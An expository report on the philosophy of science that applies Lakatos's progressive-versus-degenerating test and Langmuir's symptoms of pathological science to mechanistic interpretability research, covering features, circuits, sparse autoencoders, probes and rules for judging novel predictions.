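# Lakatos's and Langmuir's tests for failing research, applied to AI interpretability

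## What Lakatos and Langmuir proposed, and why they are applied to interpretability

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who taught at the London School of Economics. Irving Langmuir (1881–1957) was an American chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1932. Each proposed a way to recognise research that has gone wrong while the people doing it still believe in it. Lakatos called a body of theory progressive if its revisions over the years keep leading to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures. Langmuir listed six warning signs that the effect a scientist is studying does not exist.

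Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. Mechanistic interpretability, its most ambitious form, tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers have found that several of the field's celebrated results are weaker than they first looked. People inside and outside the field disagree about how worried to be, and Lakatos and Langmuir wanted to settle this sort of disagreement by something more reliable than people's impressions.

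### Popper's rule and what Lakatos found wrong with it

Lakatos developed his test in response to Karl Popper, whose department he joined in 1960. Popper had argued in 1934 that a theory is scientific if its supporters can say in advance which observation would prove it wrong. "All swans are white" meets this standard because one black swan would disprove it. On the plainest reading of Popper's rule, a scientist should drop a theory that fails a well-run test.

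Scientists mostly do not abandon a theory when an observation contradicts it, and Lakatos thought they were mostly right. Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) show why. Newton's mechanics gives the wrong figure for the slow drift of Mercury's orbit around the sun, but astronomers who had known this for decades kept the theory until Einstein's came along. Similarly, if the earth circles the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Nobody could detect this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published in 1543, because it was too small for any instrument before 1838. A strict Popperian in 1600 would have rejected the idea that the earth moves.

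There is a point of logic underneath. A central theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Newton's three laws and his law of gravitation do not tell anyone what will appear in tonight's sky; for that an astronomer also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, and some assumptions about telescopes and the atmosphere. Write H for the central theory, A for the added assumptions and O for the observation that they jointly predict. A failed test then gives this argument:

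- If H and A are both true, then O.
- O does not happen.
- So H and A are not both true.

The scientist can't tell from the argument which of the two to give up. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, used the chemist William Prout to show how badly a hasty choice can go. Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, and in 1860 one of the best of them, Jean Stas, declared the idea baseless. His measurement was fine, but the mistake was in the assumption, so ordinary that nobody had written it down, that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that react alike, and chemists could not explain the 35.5 until Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists worked out, after 1910, that such mixtures exist.

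### The parts of a research programme

A scientist can protect almost any theory from any one test, so Lakatos judged research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that researchers revise over the years and that share a hard core, the central claims researchers do not give up when a prediction fails. They instead revise the protective belt, the auxiliary assumptions and methods around the core. Lakatos's negative heuristic is the rule that researchers blame the belt, not the core, for a failed prediction. The positive heuristic is the programme's plan for developing the belt, a partly spelled-out set of hints about which simplification to remove next.

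Lakatos illustrated this in his lectures with an invented story. A planet strays a little from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The Newtonian keeps the theory, proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling the first one off course, and calculates where it must be. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing. He then proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, calculates the cloud's position and has a satellite sent to look. If the satellite records no cloud, he may question the theory behind its instruments. A strict Popperian would call this man a cheat, but Lakatos considered him a model scientist because each of his excuses adds a new claim that somebody can check, and confirming one would mean discovering a new planet or dust cloud.

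Newton's planetary models illustrate the positive heuristic. He began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. Then he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity, as his third law required. He added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning, and only then allowed the planets to pull on one another. He made almost none of these changes in response to observations that conflicted with his models. He knew that his early models were false and roughly what would replace them.

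### Progress and degeneration

Stubbornness of this kind needs a limit, or any doctrine could count as science. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, set the limit by defining progress for a series of theories in which each theory repairs some failure of the one before and keeps whatever that one got right. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, meaning one that people had no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise, whether because it predicts nothing new or because none of its new predictions come true.

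A reader can check immediately whether a new theory makes new predictions by comparing it with the old one, but confirming those predictions may take an indefinite time, as Lakatos admitted. He also wavered over how much confirmation to require. The 1970 wording requires each new theory to lead to an actual discovery, whereas the 1968 paper requires more testable content at every step but confirmation only "intermittently". The Newtonian who predicts a hidden planet would fail the 1970 version the first time a telescope failed to find it. The 1968 version is fairer to a young field, and it seems closer to how Lakatos treated his own favourite examples.

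The opposite of a progressive step is an ad hoc revision, a change that removes a failure without adding testable content that is later confirmed. A crude example is the claim that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen. Lakatos was more lenient than Popper even here, and could accept a list of exceptions for a while, provided that researchers kept treating them as problems to solve.

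Lakatos gave his two best-known illustrations in a 1973 radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*. One is the return of Halley's comet. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, most people thought comets were warnings from an angry God, and Kepler had proposed, in a little-known theory, that they moved in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets travel in closed ellipses and must return. Edmond Halley calculated from observations of a short stretch of one comet's path that it would return, and it did, decades later, after both he and Newton had died. Lakatos says Halley predicted the return seventy-two years ahead and "to the minute", which is an exaggeration, since Halley's own forecast was for around the turn of 1758 to 1759. The example holds without that precision, because no rival theory gave anyone a reason to look for the comet.

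Marxism was Lakatos's example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions of their own, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. These were bold predictions of the kind Lakatos wanted, but they failed. Marxists then explained each failure. For instance, they used a theory of imperialism to explain the workers' rising living standards. None of the explanations led to a new fact. Marxism thus degenerated in both ways, first by making novel predictions that failed and later by making none.

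Lakatos had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary, had spent time in one of the regime's prison camps, and had turned against Marxism by the time he reached Britain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific, so that result is not independent evidence for the criterion. Halley's comet supports it better, although much still depends on what "novel" means. Lakatos later softened his view on that point, and philosophers still dispute it.

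Lakatos's test sets no deadline for abandoning a programme. In his view, every programme always has unexplained failures, so failures alone are not enough to condemn one. New programmes deserve lenient treatment because they may take decades to get going. A degenerating programme can recover, and staying with it is not dishonest as long as its members keep the record public. In the 1968 paper he added that nobody should eliminate a theory before a better one exists.

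### Langmuir's six symptoms

Langmuir's test is much more homely. He set it out in a talk on what he called "the science of things that aren't so", which he gave on 18 December 1953 at General Electric's Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, according to Langmuir and Hall (1989), in *Pathological Science*. He never published it. The tape of the talk disappeared, and the text survives because Robert Hall transcribed a poor disk recording that had turned up among Langmuir's papers in the Library of Congress. In that transcript, Langmuir (1968), in *Pathological Science*, went through a string of cases, among them extrasensory perception, flying saucers and the N-rays that a French physicist believed he had discovered. From these cases he drew six symptoms. In plain words:

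1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not produce a stronger one.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect, or emerges only from a very large number of measurements.
3. Its supporters claim great accuracy.
4. They explain it with fantastic theories that go against experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spur of the moment.
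6. The share of supporters rises to somewhere near half and then falls gradually to nothing.

Langmuir used the term "pathological science" for sustained research into effects that do not exist, by honest people who fool themselves.

Lakatos judged a series of theories over time by what researchers predicted and whether it happened. Langmuir judged the quality of the evidence for one effect, which an outsider can begin to do after a single visit to the laboratory. The two tests can therefore give different verdicts. A degenerating programme may study real things, such as wages and revolutions, and a thriving programme may include one bogus effect. The tests overlap at Langmuir's fifth symptom, because an excuse thought up on the spot is usually also an ad hoc revision.

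Langmuir's list is also rougher than Lakatos's definitions. He gave no rule for how many symptoms are enough, and some of them appear in sound research. The yearly shift of the stars was real, but for three centuries it was too small to detect, and then it was only just detectable, which is the second symptom. The list works best as a prompt to check for self-deception and should not settle a case by itself.

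### What interpretability researchers do

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections, so no programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a series of long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These numbers are called activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete account of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

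The work starts from features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally. A curve is a simple example. *Curve Detectors* reports neurons that respond to curved lines in every vision model its authors explored in detail. Many researchers take a feature to be a direction in the activations, meaning a particular mix of neurons that rises and falls together, and not necessarily a single neuron.

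A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. For example, image networks fairly consistently detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then join the two detectors into one that responds to either. *Zoom In* also claims that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks, which would let researchers apply what they learn from one network to others.

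Single neurons often make poor features. Bereska and Gavves mention a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

Superposition lets two neurons store five features if only one is active at a time. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet, with the five arrows evenly spaced around a circle. The features are read back by measuring how far the activations point along each arrow. When only feature 1 is active, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every score and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active,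 the same procedure returns feature 2, which is off, and misses the two that are on. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at a time. A standard toy model in the field works similarly, except that training finds the arrows, and in that model a network packs in more features as they become sparser.

If superposition is right, researchers need a tool to separate the overlapping features, and the best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few candidate features, picked from a list much longer than the number of neurons. Training penalises inaccurate rewriting and the use of too many candidates at once. Applied to the neuron that responds to cats and cars, an SAE might use one candidate for cats and another for cars, though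 researchers don't specify either one in advance. A person or another AI system then labels each candidate after examining the inputs that activate it.

A linear probe, by contrast, starts from the label. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model detects that a sentence is about money. She collects the activations for a thousand sentences, labels each sentence yes or no, and trains a simple classifier, a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off, to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also sorts new sentences correctly, the information was present in the activations, but she has not shown that the model uses it. Bereska and Gavves place such classifiers among the concept-based methods, which start from human concepts, whereas mechanistic work starts from the network's components.

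### Correction or decline

Mechanistic interpretability attracted large hopes, and in April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. But researchers have found several of the field's celebrated methods weaker than first claimed. One is sparse autoencoders, which a Google DeepMind team compared with linear probes and then made a lower priority. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went much further and described DeepMind's move as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They argue that the field has failed to give insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, and they blame a flawed foundational assumption, which in Lakatos's terms belongs to the field's hard core.

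Three months later, Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that technical innovation in the field had been remarkably fast and that success stories were multiplying. He still called it an awkward time, because he and his colleagues had grown used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field needs philosophers as lasting partners in clarifying its concepts and refining its methods. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, discusses an analysis by the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey that draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described science as long settled periods broken by revolutions. There does not seem to be a full appraisal of the field by Lakatos's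 criteria. Any verdict of "progressive", "degenerating" or "ad hoc" without a named source is therefore a new application of his definitions to the published record, which readers may interpret differently.

Interpretability's disappointments don't by themselves show that the field is in decline. Newton's programme had plenty too, and the circuits work is young by Lakatos's standards, since *Zoom In* appeared only in March 2020. Replacing a failed method with a better one is ordinary correction. A field is in decline when its researchers instead explain why the failure doesn't count, and then nobody predicts anything new. Judging interpretability therefore requires looking at which of these has followed its failures.

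## Stating which interpretability programme is being judged

Anyone assessing how interpretability has responded to its failures first has to define "interpretability". Lakatos identified a research programme by its hard core, so two people who specify different hard cores can agree about every experiment and still reach opposite verdicts.

Lakatos's invented story of the straying planet resembles the real case of Uranus. Nineteenth-century astronomers explained its irregular orbit by proposing an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), a paper on the foundations of quantum physics, treats this as a textbook case of a progressive programme. Newton's laws belonged to the hard core and the list of planets to the protective belt. If the core had included the claim that the sun has seven planets, the discovery of Neptune would have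 counted against the programme.

### A template from neuroscience

The best example to follow comes from neuroscience. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, appraised the practice of using artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had concluded that the networks are false models of human vision because small changes to an image can fool them but not people. Doerig and colleagues replied that such a failure refutes one model, and that the practice as a whole needs a different kind of judgement.

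They first stated the hard core in a short box. In brief, researchers can best understand the brain's computations by modelling them in artificial networks, each specified by its architecture, input data, training objective and learning rule. They then distinguished the programme from its neighbours. For example, its members add biological detail only when they need it to explain behaviour or brain recordings, whereas some other projects try to copy a brain in full. They also ruled on edge cases, for example by including language models that start from words instead of raw sound.

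Next they separated the belt from the toolbox. The belt consists of hypotheses that can turn out false, such as the hypothesis that a certain kind of network is a good model of human vision. The toolbox consists of the methods researchers use to build networks and compare them with brains.

Finally, Doerig and colleagues traced the history of the protective belt, including its setbacks. An early model called HMAX matched the responses of single neurons in one visual area, but it could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs, and the belt shrank. Networks trained on large photo collections then matched activity along much of the visual pathway. Critics objected that these networks needed huge numbers of labelled examples, which people do not need, and that signals in them travelled only forwards. Researchers responded with networks that had feedback connections, which fitted the brain's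 timing better, and networks that learned without labels, which fitted brain data about as well as the older kind. Doerig and colleagues also cited new predictions that experiments had confirmed, and judged the programme "highly progressive".

They distinguished roadblocks, which stop a programme, from signposts, which show where to improve it, and classed every controversy they reviewed as a signpost. They even reported that agreement between the newest networks and the visual system had been falling for years, and took this as a reason for neuroscientists to develop their own models. That may be right, but they never said what a roadblock would look like, and they work in the field they were judging. An appraiser who copies their approach can guard against both problems by writing down at the start what would count as a roadblock.

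### Three candidates

At least three interpretability programmes could be appraised in this way. Their researchers have not usually written down a hard core, so the cores given here for input attribution and probing are reconstructions.

Input attribution explains a network's answer by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. If a network labels a photograph "dog", a common method calculates how much the "dog" score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shows the result as a heat map over the picture. The programme's hard core would be the claim that such scores reveal why the network answered as it did. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, this was the dominant approach in computer vision when Chris Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". He wanted to distinguish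 his work from these heat maps, which were facing growing scepticism.

The hard core of probing would be that a network represents whatever a simple enough classifier can read from its activations. Language researchers were using probes by 2016, and critics soon complained that the probes lacked proper baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Researchers responded with stricter probes and experiments that intervene on the network, both of which revise the protective belt.

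The mechanistic programme asks for more than a successful probe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for saying that a network represents a property. Take the property of being a sentence about money:

- Information: a probe can tell from the activations whether the sentence is about money.
- Use: if a researcher removes that information from the activations, the network does worse at tasks that depend on it.
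- Misrepresentation: if a researcher copies the relevant activations from a sentence about money into the processing of a sentence about gardening, the network becomes more likely to treat the second sentence as being about money.

An ordinary probe tests only the first condition.

The label "mechanistic" doesn't settle which papers belong to the programme, because researchers use it in four ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish them as follows:

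- Narrow technical: research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals.
- Narrow cultural: any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic.
- Broad cultural: any interpretability research at all.

The choice of definition affects the verdict, because a successful probe counts in favour of the mechanistic programme under the broad technical definition but in favour of a rival under the narrow one. The two cultural definitions refer to groups of people or a whole field. Lakatos judged series of theories, so neither definition can identify a programme in his sense.

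The narrow technical use fits best, although some researchers define it too strictly by requiring a complete causal chain from input to output. That would exclude even induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings. Induction heads are components that help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking back to an earlier "A" and what came after it. They are one link in the chain, and a complete account would also explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what it found into the prediction.

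### What the mechanistic programme holds fixed

The closest thing the mechanistic programme has to a founding statement is the set of three claims in *Zoom In*:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
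3. Universality: similar features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues modelled this list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of them. The other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but cell theory survived. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were worth stating even if one of theirs turned out to be just as wrong.

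They also wrote that universality, unlike the claims about features and circuits, could be false without being "completely fatal" to circuits research. If it were false, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one instead of compiling something like a periodic table of features. They called their own evidence for universality anecdotal. So universality belongs to the protective belt, and the existence of understandable features and circuits belongs to the hard core.

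The claim about features needs splitting further, because it also says that features correspond to directions. Researchers have since found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, which does not fit along one direction. elsiejang1 describes this as undermining an assumption the field had inherited. Interpretability researchers kept looking for features anyway, so "features are directions" has worked like part of the protective belt, even though the 2020 essay placed it inside a core claim.

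Olah and colleagues offered the claims both as facts about networks and as advice on useful ways to think about them. An appraisal should consider only the factual reading. An experiment can't refute advice, so someone who switched to that reading after a failure could protect the programme from any contrary result.

Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) gives reasons for drawing the boundary elsewhere. Sharkey argues that the field inherited a paradigm, Kuhn's term for a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of thinking as a product of networks of simple units. He describes two waves within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly tried to show that networks had any understandable structure, and often looked for it in single neurons. This wave reached a crisis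 over neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with detailed work on superposition, and sparse autoencoders became its main tool. Sharkey thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025.

His proposed third wave, parameter decomposition, aims to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should make no difference to inputs that don't use that fact. He calls these components mechanisms and treats them, instead of features, as the fundamental unit, so the proposal would change more than the tools. A feature is then just a property of the input that activates some mechanism. He stressed that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show that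 this works in practice.

In Lakatos's terms, the move from single neurons to directions revised the protective belt, because researchers kept looking for features throughout. The move to mechanisms is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how the appraiser defines the hard core. Sharkey has left the programme if the core includes the claim that features are the fundamental unit, but he has only revised the belt if the core is limited to the claim that there is understandable structure.

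Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a core of the wider kind. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that mechanistic interpretability is a principled way to understand networks because networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They require an explanation to be about the network itself rather than the product built around it, to refer to things that really exist in the network, to trace causes step by step, and to be falsifiable. It must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. Suppose two calculators multiply equally well, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up answers in a table. An account based on repeated addition would predict both machines' answers but would be wrong about how the second one works.

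This view depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, this is the claim that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They call its truth a "load-bearing question" for the field and say that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to consider changing direction. A hard core should work this way. But they don't argue that the principle is true, and they don't define the "explanatory complexity class" of systems it covers. The principle is so broad that hardly any experiment could threaten it.

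The rest of this report uses an intermediate version of the core, the claim that networks compute with features, joined into circuits, that people can find and understand. Olah and colleagues committed to it early, and it is specific enough for Sharkey to dispute part of it. A reader who prefers the wider core may want to check whether the verdict changes.

### One failure, two verdicts

Feature splitting, a well-known problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), shows how much the wording matters. Researchers choose how many candidate features an SAE may use. When they allow more, features split, and there is no size at which the splitting naturally stops. In elsiejang1's illustration, a medium-sized SAE might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one might have separate features for golden retrievers, poodles and German shepherds. A still larger one might separate golden retriever puppies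 from wet golden retrievers.

Suppose the hard core is that SAE latents, the candidate features an SAE learns, are the network's units. The network is the same whichever SAE a researcher trains on it, so its units should not depend on the SAE's size. A larger SAE should keep the dog feature and add rarer units that the smaller one missed. Instead, the dog feature breaks up, so the two sets of latents can't both be the network's units, and nothing shows which set to trust. This failure counts against the hard core.

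If the hard core is "networks compute with features we can find", it predicts nothing about SAEs without the added assumption that training an SAE to use few candidate features at a time will recover the network's features. When an SAE fails to recover them, a researcher can reasonably blame that assumption. Sharkey does this when he says that feature splitting suggests sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise for. His alternative limits splitting, because components that must add up to the network's weights can't be divided indefinitely.

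The second wording is much more favourable to the field, so people may be tempted to adopt it only after the failure has happened. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state in a footnote that they do not commit to the SAE account of what features are. They wrote this in 2025, after researchers first reported splitting in 2023, so the footnote can't show that SAEs were never part of the core. The 2020 essay is better evidence that they were not, because it did not tie the programme to one method. Olah and colleagues already knew that some neurons respond to unrelated things, and they hoped either to "unfold" such neurons into pure features or to train networks that lack them.

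The same rule applies to critics, who should not add SAEs to the hard core just because SAEs disappointed people. If particular researchers claimed that SAE latents are the network's true units, an appraiser can judge that claim as a separate, smaller programme, which has done badly.

### Is interpretability a programme at all?

Some people would object that interpretability is a set of tools, such as probes and SAEs, that can be useful but not progressive. This is right about some uses. If a company trains a probe to flag harmful requests, it needs to know how many the probe catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. Lakatos's test adds nothing to this, and the probe's success does not support any theory of how networks work.

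The objection fails once researchers use a tool to explain a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability cannot be "a purely engineering affair" because the tools have theories built into them. Anyone who uses an SAE to find features assumes that features are linearly represented and that few are active at a time. Some popular designs also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. These assumptions can be false, and Doerig and colleagues put assumptions of this sort in the belt, while the training method itself goes in the toolbox.

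A more serious objection is that the field is too young to have a paradigm. Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that interpretability uncomfortably resembled Kuhn's account of fields without one, since researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. If researchers share no assumptions, there may be no hard core to write down. Sharkey disagrees, but concedes the field could well count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience.

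Lakatos's test needs only one group that keeps a core fixed while revising the rest. Kuhn asked whether a whole field agrees, but Lakatos expected rival groups. Physicists have never agreed on what quantum mechanics implies about the world, yet *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) sorts the leading views into programmes by what each one keeps fixed. Everett-type views keep the rule that quantum states always evolve without sudden collapses, while Bohm-type views keep the idea that particles have definite positions. The paper adds that working on such a programme can be rational before any experiment distinguishes it from its rivals, provided that it is making theoretical progress. Interpretability research can be sorted into programmes in the same way.

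A programme's youth still affects how much confidence a verdict on it deserves. *Scientific Promise* (2026) discusses the philosopher Larry Laudan, who thought it rational to pursue whichever research tradition is solving problems at the highest rate. The paper notes that the same programme can look slow over one stretch of years and highly successful over a longer one. An appraisal of interpretability should therefore state the period it covers.

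### A form to fill in

The left-hand column below works for any programme, and the right-hand column fills it in for mechanistic interpretability. The entry on the plan of development draws on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series of articles that Olah and others continued at Anthropic.

| What to write down | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Programme and years | Explaining networks by their causal mechanisms, March 2020 to October 2026 |
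| Hard core, in one sentence | Networks compute with features, joined into circuits, that people can find and understand |
| Where the wording comes from | Condensed from *Zoom In*, which appeared before the SAE failures |
| Belt | Features are directions; networks store them in superposition; similar features form in different networks; training for sparsity recovers them |
| Tools | SAEs, probes, editing weights and activations |
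| Plan for developing the belt | Understand small circuits first, then look for larger structure, such as patterns that recur across a network |
| Rivals, and what each holds fixed | Attribution: scores on the input explain the answer. Probing: a network represents what a simple classifier can read. Behavioural testing: inputs and outputs are enough |
| What would count as a roadblock | Strong evidence that people cannot understand most of what drives a network's behaviour, or a run of replacement methods with no confirmed new prediction |
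| Another reasonable hard core | Networks contain mechanisms that people can understand, whether or not features are the basic unit |
| Does the verdict change under it? | Fill in last |

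## Deciding which predictions count as novel

One roadblock in the form is a run of replacement methods with no confirmed new prediction. An appraiser needs a rule for what counts as new to apply this entry, and Lakatos and his colleagues changed their minds about that rule. The choice of rule matters for interpretability because theories of neural networks often explain behaviour that people had already noticed.

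### Three rules applied to Mercury

Philosophers debating which predictions count as novel usually use Mercury's orbit as their example. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, moves a little with each orbit, and the pull of the other planets explains most of the movement. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the unexplained remainder in 1859, and later astronomers put it at about 43 seconds of arc per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounted for the unexplained 43 seconds.

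According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos originally counted a fact as novel for a programme only if no rival predicted it and nobody knew it yet. Under this rule, Einstein gets no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years. This was awkward for Lakatos, who had used Mercury as an example himself.

There is a good reason to count a prediction as novel only if the fact was unknown when the theory was proposed. Nobody can adjust a theory to fit an unknown fact, so an appraiser only has to compare dates. Someone who believes that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them can account for every fossil in every museum, but the belief gets no credit under this rule. Still, it is hard to see why the date itself should matter. If Le Verrier had withheld his result on Mercury's orbit until 1916,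 general relativity would have matched the orbit just as well, and Einstein would have received full credit.

Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed amending the test so that a known fact can also count as novel, provided that no rival predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it. Lakatos accepted this in a paper they wrote together, published in 1976 after Lakatos's death. They described the Mercury result as an unintended by-product of a theory Einstein had designed to solve other problems.

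But Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 he tested an earlier version of his theory on it and got 18 seconds of arc per century instead of 43. If "devised to explain" refers to what a scientist hoped to explain, Mercury is a doubtful case under Zahar's rule too.

John Worrall, another philosopher from Lakatos's circle, proposed a criterion called use-novelty, under which a fact supports a theory if the scientist did not use it to build the theory. Einstein's calculation for Mercury needed the speed of light and the strength of gravity, but both figures came from other measurements, so he could not adjust the theory until the answer came to 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury's orbit therefore fully supports his theory, whatever he hoped to explain. If he had added an adjustable number to his equations and picked its value to match Mercury, the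 match would not have supported the theory.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2014) distinguishes three kinds of novelty. A fact has temporal novelty if it was not already known, theoretical novelty if the available rival theories did not predict it or predicted the opposite, and use-novelty if it played no part in constructing the theory. She thinks use-novelty comes closest to the common feeling that nobody should use the same evidence both to build a theory and to support it.

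Evidence used to build a theory can sometimes still support it, though. A carpenter who measures a table and concludes that it is 120 centimetres long has based the conclusion on the measurement, and the measurement still supports it very well. Mayo argued in a 1996 book that use-novelty matters only when it makes a test severe, meaning that the theory would probably have failed the test if it were false. *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments* disputes this and defends use-novelty as valuable in its own right. Worrall's question is more practical for someone judging a field from outside, because it is easier to find out what evidence went into a theory than to estimate how likely a false theory was to fail.

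A workable rule counts a fact as novel for a theory if the theory's rivals gave no reason to expect it (Lakatos's condition) and researchers did not use it to build the theory (Worrall's). In interpretability the second condition is often easy to check, since papers usually report what a method was trained on. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct a network's activations, so accurate reconstruction is not novel. If a researcher labels a latent "golden retrievers" after looking at the twenty inputs that activate it most, those inputs can't support the label. She could support it by correctly predicting how the network will behave on new inputs when she switches the latent off.

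### Three ways to be ad hoc

Novel predictions earn credit for a revision, and a revision that earns none is ad hoc. Lakatos distinguished three kinds, and the solar system supplies examples of each:

- **No new content.** A Newtonian declares that Mercury is an exception. The conflict disappears and there is nothing further to check.
- **New content, none of it confirmed.** Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers could look for it, and they did for decades, but it was not there.
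- **A change foreign to the programme's own plan.** Imagine an astronomer who draws a curve through the errors in the predicted positions of Uranus, extends it by a year, and gets next year's position right. He has made a new prediction and it came true. But the Newtonian plan was to look for the pull of further bodies, and his curve has nothing to do with gravity.

Le Verrier predicted Neptune by the same reasoning that later led him to propose Vulcan. Both proposals followed the Newtonian plan and made new predictions that could be checked, so nobody could have told in advance which would turn out to be ad hoc. A charge that a proposal is ad hoc because none of its new predictions has been confirmed should therefore be dated, since it may no longer apply after a later confirmation.

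The third kind is the hardest to judge, because the appraiser has to know what the plan was. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, notes that Lakatos admitted a programme's hard core and plan can be identified only with hindsight. Allan thinks appraisers need clear rules to keep them from choosing their material arbitrarily, but says he has none to offer. Taking the plan from something researchers wrote before the failure, as the form does, gives appraisers less room to choose, but it doesn't help if the programme's members never wrote a plan down.

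### Why risk matters

The comparison with rivals is meant to reward risky predictions, and the American psychologist Paul Meehl explained why they deserve more credit. Meehl (1967) noticed that better experiments give theories a harder test in physics but an easier one in psychology. A physicist's theory usually predicts a number, so a more precise instrument gives a wrong theory less room to pass by luck. A psychologist's theory often predicts only a direction, for example that anxious students will score lower than calm ones. Almost any two groups of people differ slightly in almost any respect, and a large enough study will detect the difference, so a worthless theory will predict the direction correctly about half the time.

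Many interpretability experiments resemble the psychologist's. Researchers can run a network on millions of inputs and detect tiny effects, so a prediction that "removing this component will change the output" is almost certain to come true.

Meehl also asked when scientists are entitled to defend a theory in Lakatos's way, by revising the belt after a failed prediction. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he argued that the theory must already have made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. He compared such a record to money in the bank. The record is a reason to think the theory worth repairing because, if the theory had no truth in it, those successes would be a "damn strange coincidence". The repair must leave the core unchanged, follow from the core and lead to new predictions. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990),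 he described the choice as whether a theory is close enough to the truth to be worth amending or should be given up.

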